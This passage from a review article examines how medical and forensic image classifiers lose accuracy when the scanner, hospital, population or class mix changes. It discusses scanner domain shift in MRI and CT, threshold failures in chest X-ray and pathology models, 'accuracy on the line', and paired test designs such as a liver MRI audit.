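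The published networks lost at least 0.23 in AUC on every external dataset, more than twice the 0.10 that Yu and colleagues call substantial. An AUC of 0.44 means that in 56% of pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the network gave the woman with cancer the lower score. The published networks lost most of the advantage they had on the validation images.

The equipment is one likely reason for the drop in accuracy. The Digital Database consists of scanned film mammograms, while INbreast, one of the external datasets, came directly from digital machines. The patients and the labelling rules also differed, and the study does not separate these causes.

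Classifiers for rare conditions in children can lose as much. *Multi-view deep learning framework for the detection of chest X-rays* describes a tuberculosis detector trained on 114,173 adult chest X-rays and then adapted to children. Its AUC was 0.903 on internal data and 0.682 on external data. The three groups of children had only 918 X-rays in total, so a sizeable part of this gap could be chance.

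### The same task on another manufacturer's scanner

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, kept the diagnostic task and training method fixed and changed the scanner manufacturer. They used seven public datasets (four CT, two MRI and one chest X-ray) and split each dataset's images into two groups by manufacturer. Within each group, they used two thirds of the patients for training, a sixth for validation and a sixth for testing. They trained one network per group, tested it on both groups' test images, and repeated the procedure ten times with different random seeds.

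Guo and colleagues compared each network's AUC on its own manufacturer's images with its AUC on the other images. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. The AUC fell in 10 of the 13 comparisons they list and rose by at most 0.013 in the others.

One comparison dominates the MRI average, which would be −0.034 without it. In that comparison, the AUC of a network trained on Siemens prostate scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505, which is no better than guessing. But part of that fall came from the test images, which were harder to classify. Even a network trained on prostate scans from the other manufacturers reached only 0.692 on them. The table removes this difference in difficulty by comparing two networks on the same test images, using the AUCs that Guo and colleagues report.

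| Task | Test images from | Trained on the same make | Trained on another make | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate tumour (MRI) | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 | 0.134 |
| Prostate tumour (MRI) | Other makes | 0.692 | 0.505 | 0.187 |
| Breast cancer stage (MRI) | GE | 0.836 | 0.796 | 0.040 |
| Breast cancer stage (MRI) | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.027 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | Maker "3" | 0.898 | 0.801 | 0.097 |
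| Enlarged heart (X-ray) | Maker "5" | 0.917 | 0.880 | 0.037 |
| Malignant lung nodule (CT) | GE | 0.932 | 0.895 | 0.037 |
| Malignant lung nodule (CT) | Other makes | 0.943 | 0.900 | 0.043 |
| Head and neck tumour (CT) | GE | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.014 |
| Head and neck tumour (CT) | Other makes | 0.943 | 0.924 | 0.019 |
| Virus status of throat tumour (CT) | GE | 0.749 | 0.738 | 0.011 |
| Virus status of throat tumour (CT) | Toshiba | 0.725 | 0.751 | −0.026 |

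Measured this way, the prostate classifiers lost a lot in both directions, while the breast MRI classifiers lost about as much as the CT classifiers for lung nodules. The evidence that MRI is the most vulnerable kind of image therefore comes from one organ, and the X-ray figure comes from one Brazilian hospital. The table omits a seventh task, kidney tumours on CT, because Guo and colleagues list a result in only one direction, a loss of 0.056.

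Many of the smaller losses could be due to chance. The AUC of the breast classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.09 to 0.14 across the ten runs, several times the size of the loss. The prostate results varied less, with standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.09. Chance can't plausibly explain losses of 0.13 and 0.19 averaged over ten runs.

### Why MRI might suffer more than CT

Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each kind of machine's settings can change the image. CT scanners measure every point on a common scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. Slice thickness, pixel size and radiation dose vary, but within fairly standard limits. Ordinary X-ray images have no common scale and depend on the energy, dose and angle of the beam.

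In MRI, the operator's settings determine how bright one tissue looks next to another. One of them is the echo time, TE, the delay between the radio pulse and the reading of the signal. The signal fades during this delay at a rate that depends on a property of the tissue called T2, so brightness is proportional to

e^(−TE/T2)

At an echo time of 80 milliseconds, a tissue with a T2 of 100 milliseconds is 22% brighter than one with a T2 of 80 milliseconds. Raising the echo time to 120 milliseconds increases the difference to 35%. Repetition time and flip angle also change the contrast, and all three settings differed between the GE and Siemens scans in the breast dataset.

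Before training, the researchers subtracted each image's mean brightness and divided by the spread of its brightness values. This corrects for an offset or change of scale across the whole image, but not for settings that change the relative brightness of different tissues. Manufacturers also process images with proprietary software whose effects outsiders don't know.

The explanation is plausible, but Guo and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and did not test it. The breast results fit it poorly, because the loss was small even though the settings differed. The prostate scans came from three Dutch centres, and the make of scanner may coincide with the centre, so some of the loss may reflect differences between their patients. Scanning the same people with several echo times would separate the effect of echo time from differences between patients.

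### Foundation models on slides from different scanners

Pathologists can scan the same glass slide on several scanners without changing the tissue or the stain. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) did this with 323 lung cancer specimens and six commercial scanners. Using five foundation models with fixed weights, they trained a classifier on 1,144 public slides to predict whether a tumour has an EGFR gene mutation, then tested it on 224 of the specimens.

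For each specimen, Carloni and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the classifier's log-odds across the six scans by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over specimens, this coefficient of variation was between 0.32 and 0.45, depending on the foundation model. For a specimen with mean log-odds of 1, a coefficient of 0.4 means that typical scans give probabilities from 65% to 80%. Changing the magnification on one scanner had less effect, with coefficients between 0.12 and 0.17.

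These figures show that the predictions depend on the scanner, but not how many diagnoses would change. Dividing by the mean also inflates the coefficient for specimens with log-odds near zero. The researchers report one AUC per foundation model (between 0.73 and 0.82) instead of one per scanner, so the loss of accuracy is unknown. The most accurate model, H-Optimus-0, also varied least.

Researchers often reduce the representations to a two-dimensional plot and look for clusters by scanner. This check failed for the foundation model UNI, which showed no such clusters even though its coefficient of 0.40 was in the middle of the range.

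According to *HERO* (2026), existing evaluations measure robustness on tiles, the small squares that software cuts from a slide, and the field still lacks tests of whole-slide predictions on real prognostic tasks across institutions. The EGFR study partly fills this gap because its model predicts a mutation from whole slides, but it covers only one task.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold fails

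Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, measured accuracy at the threshold a laboratory would use. The task was to tell dividing cells, which pathologists count to grade a tumour, from cells that only look as if they are dividing. The data were 4,435 cells from 150 breast cancers, 50 imaged on each of three scanners. The researchers trained the classifier and chose the threshold on images from two scanners, then tested on the third, taking each scanner in turn as the new one.

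Foundation models are slow, so the researchers also trained small networks to reproduce a foundation model's answers. These networks ranked cells on the new scanner better than a small network trained directly on the experts' labels, with an AUC of 0.879 to 0.894 against 0.872. The F1 score, which depends on the threshold, hardly differed (by −0.007 to +0.013).

The old threshold did not suit the new scores. On the Hamamatsu S360 scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but a small network labelled only 21% as dividing. Across the three scanners, choosing the threshold with the new scanner's labels raised F1 from 0.725 to 0.762 for the copy of H-optimus-0. A correction that needed no labels reached the same score, a gain of 0.037 with an interval from 0.022 to 0.053. The original foundation model scored 0.814, so the threshold accounted for a little under half of the gap between the two.

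Gao and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 with the same pattern. When laboratories rescanned slides on other machines, the AUC of foundation models stayed mostly stable but their probabilities shifted, so a fixed threshold caught a different share of the cases, as expected from the worked example with an offset.

The failure can be nearly total, as a study of pneumonia in children's chest X-rays found in September 2026. Nazim-E-Alam, of American International University-Bangladesh, trained networks on 5,824 images from Guangzhou in China and tested them without changes on 3,257 images from Bangladesh and 1,077 from Vietnam. PYCAD's *Pediatric CXR Model Ranks Abroad, Frozen Threshold Barely Fires*, a software company's account of the study, gives these results:

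| Test images | AUC | Sensitivity at the Guangzhou threshold | Sensitivity at a more lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | 0.976 | 95.1% | not given |
| Bangladesh | 0.798 | 6.2% | 69.0% |
| Vietnam | 0.742 | 0% | 15.9% |

The ranking was less accurate in both countries, with the AUC falling by 0.18 in Bangladesh and 0.23 in Vietnam. Both losses are substantial by the cut-offs in the radiology review. A classifier with an AUC of 0.74 still has some use, unlike one that misses every case.

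The threshold was the one with the highest specificity that still caught at least 90% of the pneumonia cases in a Guangzhou tuning set. It was extreme, at a probability of 0.9999728, or log-odds of 10.5. If the scores of children with pneumonia are normally distributed with the same spread in both countries, the drop in sensitivity from 95.1% to 6.2% means that their average score was 3.2 standard deviations lower in Bangladesh. The more lenient threshold also came from Guangzhou data, and its results in Vietnam were still poor, so the extreme threshold made the failure worse but did not cause it.

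In Bangladesh, the networks may have ranked images partly by features outside the lungs. Their AUC was 0.719 on images that showed only the background and 0.667 on images that showed only the border. The children, X-ray machines and labelling rules all differed between countries, so the study doesn't show how much of the loss came from a measurement shift.

A classifier's probabilities do not always become less reliable when the machine changes. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a network trained on medical images and text, on a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. For enlarged hearts, its probabilities were too confident by about the same amount on both makes of machine. For collapsed lungs, they were least reliable on one make, but that group also had the fewest positive cases, so the equipment may not be the cause.

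Most published tests would not detect a failed threshold because they report only the AUC. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025), which covers ten models and data from six countries, emphasises specificity at the threshold that gives 95% sensitivity. This is closer to how a hospital uses a classifier. But if researchers recalculate that threshold for each dataset, they do not learn what happens when a hospital keeps its old threshold.

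### Accuracy on the line

A hospital choosing among several classifiers usually knows only their accuracy on the developers' data. How much accuracy they all lose on new equipment is a separate question from whether the best one is still the most accurate there. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied the second question by plotting accuracy on familiar data against accuracy on new data for more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks.

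They drew the plots on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the z for which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, so 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of everyday photographs, the line explained more than 99% of the variation between models. All the models lost accuracy by predictable amounts, and the more accurate models remained more accurate.

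Miller and colleagues tested models on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras that were not in the training data. These cameras differ in angle, lighting and background from place to place. A straight line relating performance on familiar cameras to performance on new ones explained 88% of the variation among models that had first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained from scratch.

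A simple theory accounts for the line. Suppose two classes have normally distributed inputs, with independent noise of equal size in every direction. New conditions shrink the difference between the class means by a factor α, multiply the noise by γ, and add a shift in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

The random shift hardly matters when there are many inputs, because a random direction is then almost perpendicular to the weight vector. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an accuracy of 84% drops to 76%, and an accuracy of 97.7% drops to 92%.

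The theory also predicts that the line should disappear when the inputs are correlated and the new conditions add independent noise, because the covariance matrix then changes shape and the order of the classifiers can change. In the tooth example, regularised LDA overtook plain LDA once the camera was noisy. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise to the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the line explained 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the photographs.

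Tissue slides from a new hospital were an even clearer exception. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, though strong random alterations of the training images reduced it. Miller and colleagues trace the shift largely to staining and imaging protocols, which differ visibly between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows tiles from a related benchmark, in which those from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another. The blood-cell study, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.62 between original and new scores, falls between this result and the straight lines.

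### Shortcuts that the average hides

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks cannot detect the harm that shortcuts do. The straight-line relation between accuracy on the original data and on new data had seemed to imply that shortcuts do little harm in practice, since a model that gained accuracy from a shortcut should lose it on new data. But if the shortcut still works in the new data, a model that uses it is more accurate on both. The researchers recommend test data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has broken the link between the shortcut and the class.

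Average accuracy can hide a loss among patients for whom a marker's meaning has changed. Suppose a hospital's marker still means the same thing for 70% of patients at a new hospital. A classifier that ignores the marker is right for 80% of patients, whether or not the marker's meaning has changed for them. A second classifier uses the marker and is right for 90% of the patients for whom its meaning is the same, but for only 60% of the rest. The second classifier's overall accuracy is slightly higher, at 81%, although it is 20 points less accurate for the other 30% of patients.

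Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched new data for subsets in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, and some covered more than half of the new data. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

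A search that picks cases because they show a pattern will include some that show it only by chance, so the size of these subsets probably overstates the problem. The chest X-ray groups are more convincing because they match diagnoses a doctor would recognise.

Overfitting can reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that wrong training labels, combined with irrelevant inputs, can make one fall as the other rises. In one experiment, the colour of handwritten digits was a clue to their class, and the clue was weaker in the new data. The relation was negative for networks that fitted noisy training labels exactly. It was positive when the labels were clean, or when the researchers stopped training on noisy labels early enough to avoid an exact fit.

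These results matter most when the candidates have similar accuracy. A straight line fitted to models that range from poor to excellent shows that an excellent model is usually safer than a poor one, but it is little help in choosing between two classifiers that are both about 95% accurate, as the tissue slides show.

### The losses side by side, and selective publication

The table lists the measured losses. The rows are not directly comparable because the studies use different measures and several changed more than the equipment.

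| Study | What changed | Result | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Dataset, for 86 radiology algorithms | 81% did worse; 49% lost at least 0.05, 24% at least 0.10 | None given |
| *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* | Internal or external test, in different studies | AUC 0.93 and 0.90 | 0.91–0.95 and 0.87–0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | Mammogram dataset | AUC from 0.71–0.95 to 0.44–0.65 | 0.43–0.45 for the lowest, 0.64–0.66 for the highest |
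| *Multi-view deep learning framework for the detection of chest X-rays* | Dataset of children's X-rays | AUC from 0.903 to 0.682 | None given |
| Guo and colleagues | Make of scanner | Mean AUC loss of 0.097 (MRI), 0.067 (X-ray), 0.02 (CT) | None given |
| Carloni and colleagues | Scanner only, same slides | Log-odds vary by 32% to 45% of their mean | None given |
| Gao and colleagues | Scanner and patients | 0.037 of F1 recoverable by moving the threshold | 0.022–0.053 |
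| PYCAD | Country, patients and equipment | AUC from 0.976 to 0.798 and 0.742; sensitivity from 95.1% to 6.2% and 0% | None given |
| Miller and colleagues | Hospital that supplied the tissue slides | Accuracy from 95% to between 50% and 95% | None given |

Selective publication could bias such a list in either direction. Many developers never run an external test, and those who get a bad result may not publish it. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy* reviewed 15 studies of skin cancer classifiers, and only one had an external test set, with 200 patients or images. The internal sets of the other 14 totaled 32,069. If developers hold back the tests that went badly, the 81% and 24% in the radiology review are too low. Yu and colleagues blame the shortage of tests largely on how hard it is to get suitable outside images, which would bias the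 results less.

Researchers who test robustness have the opposite incentive, because a large loss makes a more interesting paper than a small one. Wang and colleagues' mammography result had 146 citations by one count. A researcher who moved a CT classifier to another manufacturer's scanner and found no change would have had little to report, and Guo and colleagues' results for throat tumours may have been published only because they were two of thirteen comparisons.

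## Tests that expose the failure and identify its cause

Most of the accuracy losses reported on new equipment come from tests in which the machine, the patients and the labelling rules all changed at once. To find out how much of a loss is due to measurement, researchers have to change only the measurement.

A paired design shows whether changed measurement conditions reduce a classifier's accuracy. Researchers measure the same objects under the old and new conditions, train the classifier on the old readings of some objects, and test it on both sets of readings from the remaining objects. Both tests use the same objects with the same true classes, so a systematic difference in accuracy can only come from the measurement. Repeating the measurements under the old conditions shows how much the results vary between repeats, as the repeated landmarking did in the vole study.

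Researchers can also use paired data to find how much of a loss retraining could recover, by training and testing a second classifier on the new readings. In the worked example with one input, retraining would recover all ten points lost to halved readings, but none of the loss from noise.

Pairing also needs fewer objects. Suppose a new camera lowers accuracy on teeth from 74% to 67%. If each camera photographs a different set of 100 teeth, the seven-point difference has a standard error of 6.4 points, so it could easily be chance. If both cameras photograph the same 100 teeth, only teeth classified correctly with one camera and incorrectly with the other add to the uncertainty. With 11 teeth going from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the standard error is 3.8 points.

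Paired data are hard to collect from patients because a second CT scan means a second dose of radiation, and the disease may progress between visits. The result applies only to the two sets of conditions tested.

Holding out one site at a time for testing, as the British Covid-19 study did with regions, uses data that hospitals already have, and the classifier gains nothing from recognising the sites it trained on. But the patients, staff and labelling habits change along with the machine, and the training sample shrinks. External validation is the most realistic test of whether a classifier will work elsewhere, but it usually changes even more, because another team collected the data, often in another period and with another definition of the disease. This makes it the least informative test of why a classifier fails.

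Neither design can separate the effects of measurement from those of population, because each patient has readings from only one machine. Comparing patients of the same age and stage helps only with recorded differences.

### An error that cross-validation hid

In *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026) tested two classifiers on 460 liver MRI examinations. Of these, 157 came from a 3-tesla Philips scanner (A), 230 from a 3-tesla Siemens scanner (B1) and 73 from a 1.5-tesla Siemens scanner (B2). The patients had fibrosis (scarring) of stage S1 to S4, where S4 is cirrhosis. Cirrhosis was present in 38% of the patients scanned on A, 61% on B1 and 52% on B2.

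One classifier was a neural network that took a single series of images as input. The other was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used 198 numbers describing the liver's shape, brightness and texture. Software calculated most of these numbers from a crop around the organ.

The researchers first ran ordinary cross-validation, with every scanner in every training fold. The forest's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was 0.726. When they trained it only on A and B1, its AUC on B2 fell to 0.171. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the forest had learned a rule that was backwards on B2.

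The cause was a software error. For some image orientations, the program placed the crop outside the liver. The crop was empty in 115 examinations, a quarter of the total, and 189 of the 198 numbers defaulted to zero. On A and B1, 74 of the 93 affected patients (80%) had cirrhosis, compared with 43% of the unaffected patients. On B2, none of the 22 affected patients did. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn to predict cirrhosis from the zeros. On B2, that rule alone would give an AUC of 0.19, because it ranks the 22 affected patients above all 38 with cirrhosis and gives the other 13 patients without cirrhosis the same score as those 38.

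Ordinary cross-validation hid the error because the training folds included affected patients from B2. The forest could learn to treat zeros from that scanner differently, perhaps identifying the scanner from the nine numbers that the error left intact. The table shows the forest's AUC on B2 before and after the researchers corrected the crops.

| Features | Task | AUC with all scanners in training | AUC with B2 held out |
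|---|---|---|---|
| With the error | Cirrhosis (S4) | 0.726 | 0.171 |
| With the error | Stage S2 or higher | 0.865 | 0.200 |
| Corrected | Cirrhosis (S4) | 0.568 | 0.519 |
| Corrected | Stage S2 or higher | 0.850 | 0.826 |

The error had inflated the cross-validated AUC for cirrhosis, which fell from 0.726 to 0.568 after the correction. The figures for stage S2 or higher are unreliable because only five patients on B2 were at stage S1.

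### Comparing patients within one scanner

So that a classifier could not gain by recognising the scanner, as the pneumonia detectors did with hospitals, Pritha and colleagues chose a measure that compares patients only with others from the same scanner. They fixed it before they calculated it for any model. They first combined two predicted probabilities into one risk score between 0 and 2:

r = P(stage S2 or higher) + P(stage S4)

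They then took every pair of patients who had the same scanner but different stages, and calculated

C = (pairs in which the sicker patient has the higher r + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

The sums run over all three scanners. As with the AUC, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier that uses only the disease rate on each scanner gives every patient on a scanner the same score, so every pair is a tie and C is 0.5.

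The measure uses all four stages, so the five S1 patients on B2 cannot dominate it. But the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patients, so B1 supplies about 60% of the pairs and B2 only about 6%. A classifier could therefore fail completely on B2 with little effect on the total.

With all scanners in training, the network had a C of 0.750 and the forest 0.723, a difference that could be due to chance. With the test scanner held out, the network's C fell to 0.646 and the forest's to 0.561, and the forest was significantly worse than the network. Ordinary cross-validation alone would have given no reason to prefer the network. Performance fell most on scanner A, where both classifiers had AUCs above 0.80 with A in training and between 0.57 and 0.61 without it.

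To see whether ordinary cross-validation would miss other errors, the researchers deliberately damaged 10%, 25% or 50% of one scanner's examinations. They set features to zero or shifted them, either at random or more often in sicker patients. Across 24 such settings, the forest's cross-validated C changed by at most 0.013, but its C with the damaged scanner held out fell by up to 0.090. The first figure covers patients from all three scanners and the second only those from the damaged one, which exaggerates the contrast. But even on the damaged scanner alone, the cross-validated C sometimes rose, by up to 0.046, when the damage was more common in sicker patients.

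The audit does not show how much of the loss came from the scanners. No patient was scanned on two machines, and holding out B1 cut the training set to 230 examinations, compared with 368 in five-fold cross-validation. The team had also used B2 to check earlier versions of both classifiers, so it was not a completely new scanner. The network's AUC for cirrhosis on B2 was higher with B2 held out (0.717) than with it in training (0.587), which may be a result of choices based on those checks. Leaving B2 out of the comparison did not change which classifier did better.

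### The same audit on tissue slides

The researchers repeated the comparison on 25,853 small image patches from lymph nodes, some containing tumour. The patches came from 51 patients at four hospitals. Three foundation models with fixed weights turned the patches into representations, which a logistic regression then classified. DINOv2 was trained on everyday images, while Phikon and Phikon-v2 were trained on tissue images. The table gives the AUC for detecting tumour under three ways of splitting the data.

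| Split | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches at random | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Each patient's patches kept together | 0.849 | 0.990 | 0.985 |
| Each hospital held out in turn | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |

DINOv2 dropped by 0.12 between the first and last rows. The middle row shows that the whole drop came from leakage between patches of the same patient, and that the change of hospital caused no further drop. Phikon-v2 dropped by 0.043 in total, and about two thirds of that came from the change of hospital.

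As in the blood-cell study, a probe could identify the site almost perfectly from the representations (AUC of at least 0.978). Rescaling each hospital's data removed everything the probe could use but did not improve the tumour classifier on new hospitals. Similarly, across 13 representations of the liver data, how well a forest could identify the scanner did not predict C on a held-out scanner (rank correlation −0.37, p = 0.21).

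Phikon and Phikon-v2 did well on new patients even though their representations encoded which slide a patch came from. For about nine in ten patches, the most similar patch came from the same slide, compared with half for DINOv2. But in both Phikon models, the difference between tumour and normal tissue pointed in the same direction from patient to patient. When the researchers used the normal-to-tumour direction from one slide to rank patches from other patients, the AUC was 0.84 for Phikon, 0.79 for Phikon-v2 and 0.61 for DINOv2.

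### A new population

Anthropologists often have to estimate the sex of a skeleton from a single bone, using a classifier trained on people from elsewhere. Hamanová Čechová, Suchá and colleagues (2025) used CT scans of 618 skulls from five countries in *Sex classification using exocranial surfaces in a multi-population sample*. They reduced the shape and size of the outer surface to principal components and trained a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes. Cross-validated accuracy was 96% on Czech skulls, 92% on Slovak and 90% on French. A classifier trained on all three groups correctly classified 82% of Egyptian and 80% of Danish skulls.

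The classifier that the researchers applied to the Egyptian and Danish skulls had a cross-validated accuracy of 92%, so it lost about 10 and 11 points, respectively. Measuring the loss from 96% overstates it, because 96% was the accuracy of a classifier trained on Czech skulls alone.

They attribute the loss to differences between the populations. Egyptian skulls were smaller on average, and Danish men and women differed less in size. The Egyptian errors fit this explanation, since a small male skull resembles a female one. When a classification required a probability of at least 90%, the classifier correctly identified 82% of the Egyptian women but only 33% of the men. The evidence for the Danes is weaker, because a test of whether the difference between the sexes varied across the five populations was not significant (p = 0.157).

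Each country's scans also came from a different model of CT scanner, and the Danish ones were of people undergoing autopsy. A scanner or processing step that made skulls look slightly smaller would also cause men to be mistaken for women. On an object as large as a skull, such errors are probably too small to explain a loss of ten points, but they may still contribute. Scanning the same few skulls on two machines would show how large that contribution is.

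Godinho, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Coupling geometric morphometrics and machine learning for mandibular sex estimation*, came closer to changing only the population. They used one surface scanner and the same 21 landmarks for 67 lower jaws from a modern Lisbon collection of people whose sex was recorded, and 18 from Jebel Sahaba, a Late Pleistocene site in Sudan. They trained 11 kinds of classifier on 70% of the Lisbon jaws. When the classifiers used both size and shape, their average accuracy was 90% on the remaining Lisbon jaws and 63% on the Sudanese ones. When they used shape alone, it was 81% and 60%.

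Size explains much of the failure. The Jebel Sahaba women had jaws about as large as those of the Portuguese men, and six of the 11 classifiers that used size called 17 of the 18 jaws male. Those six classified 11 of the 18 jaws correctly, one more than they would have by calling every jaw male.

The sex of the people buried at Jebel Sahaba was never recorded, so the reference labels are earlier estimates from hip bones and skulls, and some may be wrong. If a classifier is right 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of its own errors, it will agree with the labels 82% of the time. For agreement to fall to 61%, 36% of the labels would have to be wrong, so label errors probably explain only a small part of the fall. The small samples are a bigger problem, since 11 right out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 83%.

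Even here, the measurements differed slightly, because software estimated the position of at least one missing landmark on 14 of the 18 Sudanese jaws, compared with 14 of the 67 from Lisbon.

### A class that is missing from the training data

A skull may also come from a population that was not in the classifier's training data. Fordisc, a program that forensic anthropologists use to estimate ancestry, applies LDA to skull measurements and assigns each skull to the nearest of its reference groups, even when the right one is missing.

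In 2009 Elliott and Collard tested Fordisc on skulls from five populations, both with and without each skull's own population among the reference groups. They concluded that the program classified fewer than 1% of individuals correctly. Siegel and Ousley repeated the test in *The Importance of Testing and Understanding Statistical Methods* (2011) and found that 18% to 32% of the cross-validated classifications were correct, significantly more than chance.

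The two results differ mainly because of the scoring. Elliott and Collard counted a classification as wrong, even if it named the right group, when its probability was below 0.8 or the skull was very unusual for that group. With many similar groups to choose from, a correct answer rarely reaches a probability of 0.8. Siegel and Ousley also gave credit for any group from the right region, while the earlier test accepted only one group per region. By that measure, removing the skull's own population left regional accuracy the same or slightly higher.

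This is weak evidence that Fordisc is safe to use on unfamiliar populations. Ousley is one of the program's developers, the published account is a short conference abstract, and an accuracy of 18% to 32% is low for identifying one person. The skulls also came from a single database, so the test does not include the error that arises when another laboratory measures a new skull.

According to *Population affinity estimation in forensic anthropology*, Fordisc's reference data cover more than 16,000 people but are largely North American, which can make the program less reliable for other populations. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a similar program, AncesTrees, classified 93% of cases correctly in its standard form but only 48% to 70% in a highly mixed group.

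### Classes that vanish, and near misses

The opposite problem arises when some training classes no longer occur in the new data. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained neural networks to find a person's position in a mine from a phone's magnetic sensor. Ore and rock distort the Earth's magnetic field slightly differently in each stretch of tunnel. The networks had to recognise 95 classes, most of which combined a marker in the tunnel with a walking direction.

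The researchers trained 112 versions of the network under each of three increasingly difficult splits and measured macro precision, the share of each class's predictions that are correct, averaged over the classes. The median was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 on a phone that was not in the training data, and 0.532 with a new person carrying a new phone. The random-split figure is far too high because overlapping stretches of the same recording appeared in both the training and test data.

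The random split was also useless for choosing a network. Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on it, those with higher scores tended to do worse on new phones and with new people. Adding the phone's tilt to the inputs raised precision on the random split, but lowered it for new phones and people when combined with the most informative magnetic inputs. People hold phones differently, so the tilt probably helped the networks recognise particular recordings.

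After 34 months the researchers went back with a phone model that had not existed during training, carried by a person whose data the networks had not trained on. For the best type of input, macro precision fell from 65.6% in the original test with a new person to 18.7%. They then rescored the same predictions in more lenient ways.

| Scoring | Macro precision | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 95 classes | 18.7% | |
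| Only the 42 classes that could still occur | 42.2% | 23.5 |
| The same, with neighbouring stretches of tunnel also counted as correct | 63.6% | 21.4 |
| Original test | 65.6% | 2.1 |

Half of the fall in average precision comes from how the average is calculated. Only part of the mine was open on the return visit, so 53 of the 95 classes could not occur. Each of those classes has a precision of zero, which multiplies the average by 42/95 even if the network is as good as before.

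The near misses are harder to interpret. The original markers were gone, and the researchers had to reconstruct their positions from plans and landmarks, which moved the boundaries between classes. A prediction of the neighbouring stretch may therefore be correct. But the lenient scoring also counts real mistakes as correct, and Platte and colleagues calculate that guessing would produce about half of the gain. Half of the wrong predictions were at least four stretches from the correct one.

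The remainder of 2.1 points therefore understates the effect of the changed conditions, especially since it includes credit for near misses, which the original test did not give. Without that credit, the remainder is 23.4 points. The true effect is between the two. The researchers treat it as a limit on how much the magnetic field had changed, but the new phone contributed too. Its sensor noise is about as large as the magnetic differences that the networks have to detect.

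Ignoring the closed classes when scoring a network can hide how often it predicts them. One type of input gave slightly higher precision on the 42 open classes than another (0.355 against 0.340), but 41% of the resulting predictions were for closed parts of the mine, compared with 12% for the other. Platte and colleagues therefore report this share alongside the precision.

They also trained some networks many times with identical settings. In one case, 34 of 77 copies failed completely and always predicted the same place. The average precision of the 77 was still 0.325, about 30 times chance, so reporting only the average would have hidden the risk of installing a failed copy.

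### Class proportions and the best threshold

A change in how common each class is can also look like a measurement shift, because it moves the best threshold. In the worked example, with class means of 0 and 2, the threshold that gives the highest accuracy is

t = 1 + ½ log(π₀/π₁)

where π₀ and π₁ are the proportions of negatives and positives. With equal proportions, t is 1. If only 10% of new cases are positive, t rises to 2.1, although the instrument and both kinds of case are exactly as before. Accuracy is 84% at the old threshold and 93% at the new one. The higher accuracy comes at a cost, because the classifier now catches 46% of the positives, down from 84%.

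An instrument that added 1.1 to every reading would also move the best threshold to 2.1 if the classes were equally common. However, the error rates at the old threshold differ between the two cases. When only the proportions change, the classifier still correctly classifies 84% of the positives and 84% of the negatives. With the offset, it correctly classifies 98% of the positives but only 46% of the negatives. Researchers can calculate these rates only if they know the true classes of some new cases.

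At the old threshold of 50%, the network in the liver audit had an accuracy for cirrhosis of 62% on scanner A, 39% on B1 and 48% on B2, the same as if it had called every patient free of cirrhosis. Thresholds chosen with the new scanner's labels gave 64%, 74% and 71%. Some of this failure may be unrelated to the scanners, because the training procedure gave extra weight to the rarer stages, which lowers the predicted probability of S4, the most common stage.

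Pritha and colleagues also tried setting the threshold without labels, so that the share of patients called cirrhotic matched the share in the training data. Accuracy rose to 57% on B1 and 67% on B2 but fell to 54% on A. Cirrhosis was present in 59% of patients on the other two scanners but only 38% on A, so the rule labelled far too many of A's patients as cirrhotic.

### Detecting a shift without labels

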